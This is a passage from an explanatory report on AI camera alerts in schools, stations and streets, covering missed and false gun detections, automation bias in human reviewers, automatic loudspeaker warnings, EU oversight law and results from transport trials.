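Reviewers had no alert to check during a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, because the school's Omnilert software did not detect the attacker's pistol. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot dead a fellow student, 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, in the cafeteria and wounded another before killing himself. The district said he was too far from the cameras, while the company's chief executive said the gun was not visible, according to ABC 17 News. A survivor sued in May 2026, arguing that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how much its software depends on distance, lighting, camera position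 and the visibility of the weapon.

Omnilert blames the district's choice of cameras for the miss. The company also notes that the same camera raised an alert when police drew their guns after the shooting, as WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting* reports. The detector could evidently recognise a gun that was close and in plain view. Removing the human check would not have helped, because there was no alert to check until after the shooting. Nashville's schools have since added the software to more cameras and installed a second detection system in all middle and high schools. These changes may catch more guns, but they will also give the reviewers more to check. A district spokesman told reporters that no single system would keep people safe, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

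### Why people approve wrong alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, where 80 students did a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that pointed out events on their instruments. The aid was usually right, and the students knew the instruments never failed. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed it was wrong.

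Professionals, too, can believe a false alert despite contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly a simulator in which a message falsely reported an engine fire. Every pilot who got the message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed it was healthy. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been present. If camera operators make the same mistake, a written statement that they "saw a gun" may be based partly on their memory of the alert's label rather than on what they saw in the footage.

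Radiologists' work is closer to a camera operator's, since they also judge images with a machine's rating in view. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw grades that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had made some of them wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggested grade was right | Correct when it was wrong |
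|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience partly protected the specialists, but they still misread most of the wrongly labelled images. The suggested grade resembles a colour level because both indicate how worried to be before the reader has formed a view. A camera operator who knows that most alerts are false might be more sceptical than the radiologists were. Operators are probably more likely to accept a wrong alert when it is red, because red alerts are more often right.

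Even a modest bias toward confirming alerts can undo the benefit of having a person check them. At the imaginary company with 100 cameras, staff get 861 yellow alerts a day, six of them real. Suppose operators confirm 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the harmless ones. They then confirm 5.7 real alerts and 43 false ones, so a confirmed alert has about a 12% chance of being real, which is above the 3.8% threshold for sending a guard. If the yellow label leads them to confirm 20% of the harmless alerts, they confirm 171 false ones and the chance falls to 3.2%. That is below the threshold, so guards should not be sent even though operators checked every alert.

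A tight crop of a hand can mislead because it leaves out the person's face, their companions and whatever they were doing a moment earlier. Enlarging the crop adds no detail. The inspector general found that the Kenwood alert arose from the position and angle of Allen's hand and the object in it, not simply from a blue bag. Allen said he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to ABC 17 News.

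Haste makes the problem worse. In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), the psychologist Keith Payne briefly showed people a Black or a white face and then a gun or a tool. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face. The inspector general found no bias in Omnilert's software, which does not consider race. But Allen's grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software can't settle that question, and a human check can introduce a bias that the detector doesn't have. Haste alone hardly explains the principal's mistake, though, because the call came 13 minutes after the alert.

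Fear of blame probably also leads people to pass alerts on. Somebody who dismisses a real gun may have to answer for a death, while somebody who forwards a false alarm can say they were being careful. Suppose a checker expects 1,000 units of trouble for dismissing a real gun and one unit for forwarding a false alarm. To minimise their own expected trouble, they will forward anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a gun, even if the harm of a needless armed response calls for a threshold of 50%. At Kenwood, the four students bore the consequences of the alert. The complaint says the principal's message to staff afterwards read "No worries" and included four laughing emojis.

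Employers can change these incentives. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A control room that reviews only missed incidents and response times gives staff no such reason to judge harmless scenes accurately. Supervisors would also have to review needless responses and accept that a careful checker will occasionally dismiss a real alert.

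### What the checker sees first

A display could show the operator the scene before it shows the software's label and score. The operator would see the whole picture, with a neutral outline around the place to look at, and several seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment. At Kenwood, the video might have shown a hand moving from a bag to a mouth. The label and score would appear after the operator had chosen "gun", "no gun" or "can't tell".

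Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When the reviewer and the AI disagree about a suspected gun, the company could therefore send the alert to a second reviewer instead of automatically accepting either judgement.

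The operator still has to know that an alert is urgent, or it will wait in the queue. The alert's level can determine its place in the queue and its sound, and the screen can show the picture without the colour. This adds a few seconds per alert, which is manageable for 21 red alerts a day, but five extra seconds for each of 861 yellow alerts would add 72 minutes of work.

A company can measure how well the check works by mixing harmless clips with false red labels into a training session. If staff approve five of 100 such clips, the true rate of wrong approvals is probably between 2% and 11%. The session must also include real dangers, because otherwise an operator who rejected every alert would get a perfect result.

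### If nobody answers

An unanswered alert can expire, go to another person or trigger a response by itself. The right choice depends on the level. Suppose the imaginary company's operator fails to answer 10% of alerts in time. If a guard automatically went to each of those, the result would be:

| Level | Unanswered alerts a day | Real | Needless walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
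| Yellow | 86 | 0.6 | 85.5 |

Sending a guard to unanswered red alerts is sensible on an ordinary day, since more than half are real. Sending one to unanswered yellow alerts would mean over 140 needless walks for each real danger. Unanswered yellow alerts should go to a second operator until their end time passes.

Passing unanswered red alerts to a second operator also helps. If this happens after 20 seconds and the second operator also misses 10%, only 0.21 red alerts a day remain unanswered, or about one every five days. This assumes that the two operators fail independently, which they won't when a crowd or a faulty camera floods both screens with alerts. The most likely reason for operators not answering is a camera that raises 40 red alerts in ten minutes, and the software would then send guards out 40 times. When alerts arrive unusually fast, the software should therefore stop acting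 automatically on unanswered alerts and phone a supervisor.

An unanswered alert is never a good enough reason to send armed police, because nobody has judged the picture. The log should record whether each alert is unopened, opened or confirmed, and who has taken charge of it, so that two operators don't each assume the other is dealing with it.

### How a cancellation reaches everyone

At Kenwood, the alert travelled further than the cancellation. A text message saying that an alert is over can arrive below a picture that somebody has already opened, and a screenshot keeps showing a possible gun for ever. Even if each of 15 recipients notices a cancellation with a probability of 95%, the chance that all of them notice is only

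0.95^15 ≈ 46%.

With five recipients, it is 77%. Shortening the list helps, but leaves fewer people who might see a real alert in time. People who can neither confirm an alert nor protect anybody have little use for it before it is confirmed, so they could receive only confirmed alerts.

The cancellation should also change the original alert. If the message links to the picture instead of including a copy, the linked page can turn grey and show "CANCELLED 7.06 PM" across the image at any zoom. Screenshots won't update, but the software can reduce this problem by printing the time and "status may have changed" inside the picture.

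A cancellation may also fail to reach people who did not receive the alert from the system. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that cancellations enter the police dispatch system automatically and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers. At 7.17, such an entry would have been 11 minutes old. But the resource officer phoned the local precinct, and the patrol received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. To find the cancellation, someone would have had to ask whether the report came from a camera alert, then match the two by place and time. Requiring staff to quote an alert number in every call would make this much easier.

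### Who may lower a level

Wrongly raising an alert to "look now" does little harm, so any trained operator, or the software, can be allowed to do it. Lowering an alert is riskier. When somebody puts a pistol in a pocket, the software's score for a visible gun drops, but the danger remains. Separate thresholds for rising and falling scores work well for a fight alert that flickers on and off, but they would let the gun alert lapse, so only a person should be able to close it.

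Requiring two people to confirm an alert before anyone acts reduces false alarms but misses more real guns. If each reviewer independently dismisses 5% of real guns and confirms 5% of harmless objects, the pair would miss 9.75% of real guns and confirm 0.25% of harmless objects.

| Rule | Real guns dismissed | Harmless objects that remain live alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 5% | 5% |
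| Both must agree to cancel | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree to confirm | 9.75% | 0.25% |

The actual gain would be smaller. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong computer instruction. Two reviewers who see the same label and talk to each other are not independent, so they should record their answers separately.

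People also need a way to override a cancelled alert. The principal at Kenwood could have had new information, such as a report from a witness who had seen a gun. The Lawyers' Committee would require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That seems too slow when there is new evidence. Anyone who sees a gun should call the police at once and describe what they saw. Only someone relying on the original image should have to go back to the reviewers.

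### What the police are told

Officers act on the description they receive. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), Paul Taylor varied the radio message that 306 police officers heard before responding to a possible trespasser in a video simulator. The man then quickly pulled a mobile phone from his pocket.

| What the dispatcher added | Officers who shot the man |
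|---|---|
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |
| Nothing | 28% |
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% |

In the simulation, one sentence on the radio more than doubled the share of officers who shot an unarmed man. Officers may behave differently on the street, but no other step in the chain is so directly linked to a death.

The Kenwood officers responded to "a suspicious person with a weapon", wording that presented the weapon as certain. A better message would say where the alert came from, how it was checked and what is visible: "Camera software flagged a possible handgun at 7.04. A reviewer has watched the video and can't rule it out. The video shows four teenagers sitting by picnic tables and no threats." It would leave out the software's 90% score, which is probably not calibrated.

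The Lawyers' Committee also wants officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. That should make them more cautious with innocent people, but it could make them careless about real guns. According to the complaint, one officer at the school muttered about "stupid AI cameras". An officer who distrusts the cameras may need to hear that a person has confirmed the gun, and how clearly that person saw it.

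### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, these overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

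In the study of two-person crews, training participants to be aware of automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed when the computer gave no alert. Article 14 sets no maximum rate of wrong approvals and no minimum time for a check. A careless reader of the article might accept a warning in the manual and a stop button as enough for a maker to comply.

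The article covers only high-risk systems, so many camera systems may fall outside it. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that generally count as high-risk, and it does not specifically include detecting a fight, a fall or a gun.

| Use of cameras | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Recognising people at a distance by face or gait | High-risk where the Act allows it, and real-time use by police in public is banned with narrow exceptions |
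| Inferring emotions or intentions from face or body | High-risk, and banned for emotions at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons |
| Dispatching police, fire or ambulance services, or setting their priorities | High-risk |
| Alerting a transport company's own control room to a fight | Probably not high-risk for that reason alone |

Graded alerts could bring a system under the Act where a single kind of alert would not. The software arguably sets priorities for an emergency service if a red level determines which incident the police go to first, but probably not if it only tells a station operator which picture to open. The wording of the list of behaviours also matters, because "hitting" describes a movement, while "about to attack" is an intention inferred from the body. Article 14 also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately, with exceptions for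 police and border authorities, but this rule applies only to remote biometric identification and not to an alert about a suspected gun.

Amendments in 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans, such as on emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight of the high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
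| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that buys software in 2026 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applies.

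Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws with suitable safeguards. The article would probably cover software that automatically banned somebody from a station. It would not cover showing an operator a picture, and an automatic announcement to a whole platform is unlikely to affect anyone enough to qualify. When the police process data to prevent or prosecute crime, a similar restriction in Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead.

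A system can still fall under Article 22 even if a person checks its alerts. The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can be the automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. By analogy, a danger score might count as the decision if the operator merely clicks "approve" and guards remove everyone the software marks red.

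Neither test would have caught the failure at Kenwood, even if European law applied in Maryland, because people made every decision that led to the search. The officials with the authority to stop it had already used that authority.

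## Automatic loudspeaker messages and sirens

A false alarm that only staff see usually wastes a few seconds of their time. If it also triggers a loudspeaker message, the people on camera and everyone nearby hear it. But a loudspeaker can warn someone on a railway track long before a guard could reach them, so companies have good reason to consider triggering the message without waiting for an operator.

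### A live voice, a recording or a siren

| | Operator's live voice | Recording played by software | Siren started by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears it | Everyone in earshot, but the operator can say who is meant | Everyone in earshot, with no way of telling who is meant | Everyone in earshot, often far beyond the scene |
| How soon it comes | After the operator has opened the alert and looked, perhaps 10 to 30 seconds | A second or two after the alert | A second or two after the alert |
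| Whether anyone can take it back | The operator can correct a mistake at once | Software can cut it off, but a correction needs another message | Software can switch it off, but people may already be running |

An operator can also look at the picture first and then play a recording, which keeps the check and makes the wording consistent.

British sites mostly leave the response to people. For *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, Joyner, Cliffe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 108 professionals about systems their organisations had installed, planned or given up. Only 8 of 69 systems were meant to respond automatically, for example by playing a recording. Nine of 67 had a two-way audio link, which someone challenged by mistake could use to explain that they work there.

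### The case for starting it automatically

The main advantage of automatic messages is speed. On a railway bridge in Pittsford, New York, a security company's staff warned trespassers through loudspeakers from 2001. daSilva, Baron and Carroll (2006) report in *Railroad Infrastructure Trespassing Detection Systems Research in Pittsford, New York* that with the original dial-up connection, about 25 seconds passed between detection and the first picture. Trains crossed the bridge at up to 60 mph, fast enough to cover about 670 metres in that time. Broadband later removed most of the delay, but an operator still needs time to look at the picture and speak.

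Automatic sound also works where there are no staff. In *Rail Trespass Prevention* (2025), the English train company Northern Trains asked suppliers for ways to stop people, without any action by its staff, from walking off platform ends onto the line, since many British stations are unstaffed. Trespass on Britain's railways caused 908,000 minutes of delay in the year to March 2024.

The saving in wages may be smaller than it seems. The system in Pittsford cost $12,660 a year to run. Most of that went on maintenance, and $860 went on monitoring by the security company. But the system raised fewer than five alarms a day, and a site with hundreds would need far more staff time.

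Playing a message by mistake usually does less harm than calling the police by mistake. A recording that wrongly told the four teenagers at Kenwood High School to go home would have annoyed them, whereas the police handcuffed and searched them.

The case for automatic warnings is most convincing when people are on the tracks. The software only has to detect that a person has crossed a line drawn on the picture, and that person is in danger whatever they intend. The right instruction is nearly always to get off the tracks.

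Even in closed areas such as tunnels and tracks, a loudspeaker message should not be the only response. Berlin's transport company, BVG, had about 80 cameras watching such areas at 16 stations by the end of June 2026. *BVG will Überwachung mit neuen Kameras ausbauen* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the cameras raised 44 alerts about people in the track area between mid-April and the end of June, or about four a week. Control-room staff check the live picture and can call the police, tell drivers to slow down or set signals to red, which protects people who can't hear a warning or choose to ignore it.

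### Britain's talking cameras

Middlesbrough, in north-east England, was an early user of street cameras that let staff speak to passers-by. By September 2006, it had seven cameras with loudspeakers alongside 160 ordinary ones, according to BBC News' *Town trials talking CCTV cameras* (2006). In April 2007, the Home Office announced that it would extend the scheme to 20 areas of England at a cost of over £500,000. Council workers would speak to people they saw littering, vandalising property or behaving drunkenly, and Statewatch reports that some areas would also play recordings of schoolchildren to shame offenders. Howell (2007), in *Talking CCTV tested*, says that control-room staff in the original system could speak directly to anyone whose behaviour they thought inappropriate, so a person made the judgement each time.

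Most claims of success come from people who sold or ran the systems. The supplier Complus Teltronic called the Middlesbrough trials "hugely successful" in a statement carried by IFSEC Global. It cited press coverage and the Home Secretary's interest, neither of which measures behaviour. In Security World Market's *Bosch delivers CCTV with loudspeakers to Plymouth City*, a local representative says an instruction from one of Plymouth's four talking cameras shames people into picking up their litter. No controlled study of the cameras' effect appears to have been published.

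Even if loudspeaker messages reduced littering, that would be weak evidence that they work in dangerous situations. Somebody who has dropped a wrapper can easily obey, while a man in the middle of a fight may fear being hit if he stops. Middlesbrough Council's *CCTV and surveillance* still describes the cameras mainly as a way to challenge littering, fly-tipping and graffiti, although operators can also use them for emergency announcements. openDemocracy's *Beware your public square* objects to this everyday use, arguing that the cameras go beyond watching people and intervene in trivial misdemeanours.

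### Trials on railways

Better evidence comes from railway trials in which researchers and operators counted trespassers. *Effectiveness of surveillance technology for the prevention of suicides in public spaces* (Joyner, Cliffe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies, including three such trials.

| Site | Sound | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge in Pittsford, USA | Live voice reading a script | 46 events in the first year | 18 in the second year, 38 in the third |
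| Path across a busy line, Finland | Automatic recording | About 18 people a day | 44% fewer |
| Path across a quieter line, Finland | Automatic recording | About 18 people a day | 18% fewer |
| Tunnel beside a station, Belgium | Automatic warning sound | 11 events in 2016 and 2017 | 2 events in 2018 and 2019 |

In Pittsford, motion detectors alerted an attendant, who looked at the picture and told any trespassers that they were on private property, could be hit by a train and had to leave. If they stayed, the attendant called the police and warned them again. In October 2001, two teenagers left after a warning, and a train crossed one minute later.

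The yearly figures cover 129 matching days in each year. All three years came after installation, so there is no baseline for measuring how much trespassing the voice prevented. The low second year also followed heavy media coverage of the fifth anniversary of two teenagers' deaths on the bridge, which may have kept people away. The US Federal Railroad Administration's guidance, *CCTV and other detection systems*, cites reductions of 18% to 60% from sound warnings and detection systems. The 60% is the fall in Pittsford's second year, but by the third year the reduction was only 17%.

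The Finnish trial is the best test of a fully automatic message. *Prevention of railway trespassing by automatic sound warning* (Kallberg and Silla, 2017) studied two illegal footpaths where a loudspeaker played "Attention! You are illegally in a railway area. Please leave immediately!" when a sensor detected someone. RESTRAIL, the European project behind the trial, reports in its summary *Video enforcement and sound warning* that trespassing fell by 38% to 50% at one site and by 6% to 30% at the other. About 10 people a day still crossed at the first site and about 15 at the second.

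The larger effect was on the line with 120 trains a day at up to 120 km/h. The other line had 21 trains a day at up to 50 km/h, so people there may have seen less reason to obey. Neither site was compared with a control site, and the weather, the season or people's need to cross could have changed between the two counts. RESTRAIL therefore treats the figures as the upper limit of the real effect. The counts with the sound on lasted only 67 and 54 days, too short to show whether the effect would wear off.

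The Belgian reduction was the largest, but it was based on only 13 events. If the true rate had stayed the same, the probability of two or fewer of them occurring in the second period would have been about 1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the operator chose the tunnel after two unusually bad years, the number of events would probably have fallen anyway.

Belgium's rail-network operator, Infrabel, also uses a mobile "Warning Box" at level crossings. Anyone who passes a closed barrier breaks an infrared beam, which sets off a three-second alarm and a spoken message. According to a news report cited by the Federal Railroad Administration, Infrabel says the device has deterred half of potential offenders. None of the three trials compared a siren with a voice at the same site, so they don't show which works better.

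### Accusing the wrong person

Only 172 of Pittsford's 3,726 alarms in three years, or 4.6%, involved trespassers. If every alarm had played the warning automatically, about 95% of the warnings would have played when there was no trespasser.

| Cause of the alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Trespassers | 172 |
| Maintenance workers on foot | 163 |
| Trains and maintenance vehicles | 1,058 |
| Animals and boats | 1,700 |
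| Nothing visible in the video | 633 |

Most of the false messages would have done little harm because they would have been played to animals such as deer. But the loudspeakers would have played the trespassing message to railway workers almost as often as to real trespassers. The Federal Railroad Administration recommends a way to disable the warning while authorised staff maintain the track. For level crossings, its *Pedestrian violation audio warning* advises switching the sound off while the gates rise, at least once they have passed 45 degrees, so that people don't hear a violation warning as the crossing opens.

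On a crowded platform, somebody would hear nearly every false message. *You, in the black jumper*, a trade-press commentary on Britain's talking cameras, points out that a loudspeaker can't single out one person the way a camera can by zooming in. An operator who tells "the man in the black jumper" to stop may embarrass other men in black jumpers. A recording can avoid this by describing the danger instead of the person. "Danger from trains, please leave the tracks" is true for both a trespasser and a track worker, while "you are illegally in a railway area" is false for the worker. One British pilot described in Joyner and colleagues' survey plays its message earlier, when someone nears the end of the platform, and warns only that they may be at risk of trespassing.

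### Provoking someone or frightening a crowd

A voice from a loudspeaker could plausibly make an aggressive person angrier, especially if friends are watching and backing down would look weak. This risk has not been measured, and the railway trials can't show how often it happens because they counted trespassers, not fights.

Automatic warnings raise more concern for people in a suicidal crisis. *Trespasser Detection Systems on Railroad Rights-of-Way* (Baron and daSilva, 2020) reports that 255 of the 541 people who died while trespassing on American railways in 2018 died by suicide. A warning about trains may persuade someone taking a short cut to leave, but it doesn't help someone in crisis, and software that detects a person on the tracks can't tell the two apart. Joyner and colleagues found no study of how sound warnings affect suicide. They cite earlier research suggesting that some people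 may act faster if they think somebody is about to intervene, and they advise caution with fully automatic sound. At places with a history of suicides, a trained person who can listen as well as speak, together with a red signal for the trains, seems better than an automatic message.

A siren could also frighten people who are in no danger. They wouldn't know from the sound what has happened or which way to go, so passengers on a packed platform might push towards the same staircase or step closer to the edge. The trials took place at a bridge, two footpaths and a tunnel, where few people were present, so they provide no evidence about crowds.

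Sound may also attract people. Anyone nearby who hears a loud order to stop fighting learns where the fight is. Some may come to help or to film, and could get in a guard's way. No trial has measured this either. The nearest evidence comes from a bridge in South Korea where, from 2012, motion sensors lit up messages of hope. Joyner and colleagues report that recorded suicide attempts there rose from 11 in 2011 to 184 in 2014, while deaths stayed at about five or six a year. The researchers who published the figures thought heavy media attention to the project might explain part of the rise. Publicity over several years differs from a crowd gathering within a minute, but the case shows that dangerous events at a site can become more frequent after a warning system is installed.

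### People who can't hear or understand

A deaf passenger, a tourist who doesn't speak the language and a teenager wearing headphones may all miss the same message. Suppose that 5% of people at a station can't hear it and 10% of the rest don't understand it. It then reaches only

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

of them, before allowing for the noise of trains. The limitation is obvious, but the trials did not measure how many people it affected.

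Adding a second language helps some people but takes time. If each version lasts four seconds, people who need the second one hear it four seconds later, and a train at 60 mph travels more than 100 metres in that time. A short tone followed by very few words, with a flashing pictogram beside the track, would cause less delay. The Federal Railroad Administration also recommends placing warning signs near the detection system so that people can read them before they reach the tracks.

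Staff should never take a lack of reaction as defiance. Somebody who keeps walking after two warnings may not have heard either of them.

### When people stop listening

People on camera can get used to messages, much as staff get used to false alarms. This is the best-documented of the risks, though the evidence is still thin. In Pittsford, trespassing more than doubled between the second and third years. Many events involved people who came back repeatedly, and daSilva and colleagues suggest these people had learned that nobody would call the police if they stayed only briefly. Fading media coverage may also explain the increase.

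If the imaginary company with 100 cameras played a message for every yellow alert, it would play 861 messages a day. If the alerts were spread evenly, that would be eight or nine a day at each camera. Only about one message every 17 days at each camera would concern real danger, so regular passengers would have good reason to ignore them.

A message can also repeat too often during a single event. If someone fishes from a railway bridge for 20 minutes and the recording plays every 15 seconds, they hear it 80 times and learn that nothing else is going to happen.

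### Two people shouting

Suppose the software raises a yellow alert for two people standing face to face on a platform and waving their arms. They are shouting, but the software can't distinguish an argument about football from the start of a fight. The company could stay silent while an operator watches, play a neutral announcement, address the two people directly or sound a siren.

The cost rule gives a threshold for each sound. The figures below are invented. As before, a missed danger costs 1,000 units, and r is the share of the harm that the response averts.

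| Response | Cost if needless | r | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Staff can see this platform. Call points are by the stairs." | 5 | 10% | 4.8% |
| "You two by the ticket machine, please move apart." | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| Siren | 300 | 20% | 60% |

An average yellow alert has a 0.7% chance of showing real danger, so it should not automatically start a loudspeaker message or siren at first, as long as somebody looks at the picture.

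What the operator sees then changes the answer. If one person is blocking the other's way, the chance of danger might be 10%, which justifies the neutral announcement but not the personal address. If one of them throws a punch, it might be 90%, and all three sounds pass their thresholds. The operator should then choose the one with the largest expected benefit:

p × r × 1,000 − (1 − p) × cost if needless.

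This gives about 90 units for the announcement, 175 for the personal address and 150 for the siren, so the operator should speak to the two people directly and send a guard. If they turn out to be laughing, the operator can close the alert without either of them knowing about it.

The least certain figure is r, which nobody has measured for fights. If a personal address provokes as much violence as it prevents, r is zero and the address is never worthwhile. This uncertainty is another reason to leave the choice to a person who can hear or see how the two people react.

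### When sound may start without a person

Software that plays a message before anyone has looked at the footage is near the top of the automation scale. This is defensible if the site meets five conditions.

The event that triggers the sound must be defined in physical terms, such as "a person beyond the platform edge", rather than as "aggressive behaviour" or "lingering for no reason". Kallberg and Silla consider automatic sound most useful where fencing isn't practical. They doubt that it would be cost-effective everywhere in countries like Finland, where trespassing is scattered along the whole rail network.

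Precision must be high at the camera that triggers the message. The company should count only the messages that somebody would hear, because false ones matter much less when the bridge is empty. In Pittsford, people on foot caused 335 alarms, of which 172 (51%) were for trespassers. Switching the warning off during maintenance would have removed nearly all the other 163.

The company can test this by running the software with the loudspeaker off and recording when it would have played a message. If 29 messages in a row would have been right, the company can be 95% confident that precision is above 90%. With 18 trespassers a day, as on the Finnish footpaths, that takes about two days. BVG's cameras each raise an average of one alert about people on the tracks every 20 weeks, so the same test on one camera would take 11 years. A company with so few alerts would have to stage the events with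 volunteers while no trains are running.

The wording of a loudspeaker message must be neutral. The message should state the danger and what to do, without accusing anyone or threatening a response that may never come. It should be just loud enough for the person in danger to hear.

The software should limit how often a message repeats. It could play the message once and again after 15 seconds, then leave any further warning to an operator. It should also merge alerts from the same event, or a score that moves back and forth across the threshold will restart the message every time it rises above it.

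Staff must receive the alert and the live picture when an automatic message or siren starts, so that they can correct a mistake, speak to the person or stop the trains. On 20 June 2002, an attendant in Pittsford warned two people on a railway bridge at 9.11 pm, but they stayed where they were. The attendant called the police, who removed them at 9.28. A train crossed the bridge five minutes later.

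## What trials in stations, trams and streets have measured

Transport companies and police forces have tested camera alerts in stations, trams and streets. None of the trials described here published results by danger level, but some recorded how often alerts were right and what staff did about them. A company should know these results before it adds colour levels to its alerts.

The fullest figures come from France, where a law of May 2023 let police and transport companies run software on live camera images at large events, including the 2024 Olympics. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers the Paris police, the Paris transport company RATP, the railway company SNCF and the town of Cannes. In London, *Smart Stations*, by the city's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL), describes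 its year-long test at Willesden Green underground station.

| Trial | Events sought | Cameras | Duration | Who evaluated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Paris | People in closed areas, crowding, sudden crowd movement, abandoned objects | 830, up to 300 at a time | 20 days during the Olympics | Official committee, using RATP's counts |
| SNCF stations | The same four | Up to 300 at a time | 56 days over six events | Official committee, using SNCF's counts |
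| Paris police | Mainly crowding, wrong-way movement, fires and people in closed areas | Cameras at event sites | Paralympics | Official committee, using police counts |
| Cannes film festival | The same kinds of event, plus guns, falls and abandoned objects | 17 | 13 days | Official committee, using the town's counts |
| Willesden Green | 11 groups, from people on the track to fare evasion | 24 | 12 months | TfL's own technology department |
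| Bremen trams | Attacks and aggressive behaviour | Nine to eleven per tram | Pilot from spring 2025 | Evaluator not named |
| Hamburg underground | Five kinds of event | New cameras at two stations | Late 2025 to early 2026 | The operator, without a final report |
| Hansaplatz, Hamburg | Physical attacks | Four at first | Three months at first, from 2023 | Police, and separately outside researchers |
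| Mannheim | Physical attacks | Police street cameras | Since December 2018 | No published independent evaluation |

In the results below, an alert is "correct" if the software recognised what it was set to recognise, and "relevant" if staff thought it was worth acting on or passing on.

| Trial | Alerts | Confirmed | Missed events | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP | 2,085 | 1,569 correct, 14 relevant | Not counted | Passed 14 to the security control room |
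| SNCF | 1,552 | About 57% correct | None found in incident records | Intervened seven times |
| Paris police | 431 | 386 correct, 55 relevant | Not counted | Intervened once in the whole trial |
| Cannes film festival | 37,194 | None that needed a response | Not counted | Handled 25,639 and sent nobody |
| Willesden Green | Over 44,000, including tests | Not published | Not published | Acknowledged over 60% of the 19,000 they received |
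| Bremen trams | 16 | 4 matched incident reports | Unclear | Nothing, as the pilot began without live transmission |
| Hamburg underground | Not published | Not published | "100%" detection for two kinds of event | Checked notices in the control centre |
| Hansaplatz | 1,400 | 11 relevant | Not published | Labelled the alerts |
| Mannheim | Not logged for evaluation as of 2023 | Not published | Not published | Watched the screens themselves |

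### People in closed areas and crowds

Software was best at detecting people in closed areas and estimating how full a place was. RATP's counts for the Olympics show that this accuracy made little difference to its security staff.

| Event | Alerts | Correct | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a closed area | 1,546 | 79% | 11 (0.7%) |
| Crowding | 346 | 88% | 1 (0.3%) |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 22% | 2 (1.0%) |

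Only 14 of the 2,085 alerts (0.7%) were relevant, the same share as for an average yellow alert at the imaginary company with 100 cameras. Abandoned objects had by far the worst accuracy but the highest share of relevant alerts, although two cases are too few to rank the three types.

Many of the people in closed areas were allowed to be there. The Comité d'évaluation calls an alert about such a person an operational false positive, as distinct from a technical one, where the software misreads the picture. TfL had the same problem at Willesden Green, where the software raised over 7,000 alerts about closed areas, 62% of them at the gates at the ends of the platforms. Whenever a train ended its journey there, the driver walked through a gate and set off an alert. TfL stopped monitoring one gate for this reason but still described these alerts as extremely useful to staff.

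Technical mistakes often occurred because camera images are flat. A person standing safely on a platform can appear to have their head and chest over the track, so the software reports someone on the rails. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a rowing and canoeing venue east of Paris, branches, animals and insects set off alerts. SNCF's software at first had trouble distinguishing passengers getting off a train from people on the track.

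SNCF says that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but this seems inconsistent with its other figures. Over all 56 days, 233 of 893 alerts about closed areas were false, and 714 of the 893 came during the Olympics. Even if all 179 alerts outside the Olympics were false, at least 54 of those during the Olympics were too. Adding the 168 false alerts about abandoned objects gives at least 222 false alerts, so at most 78% were correct.

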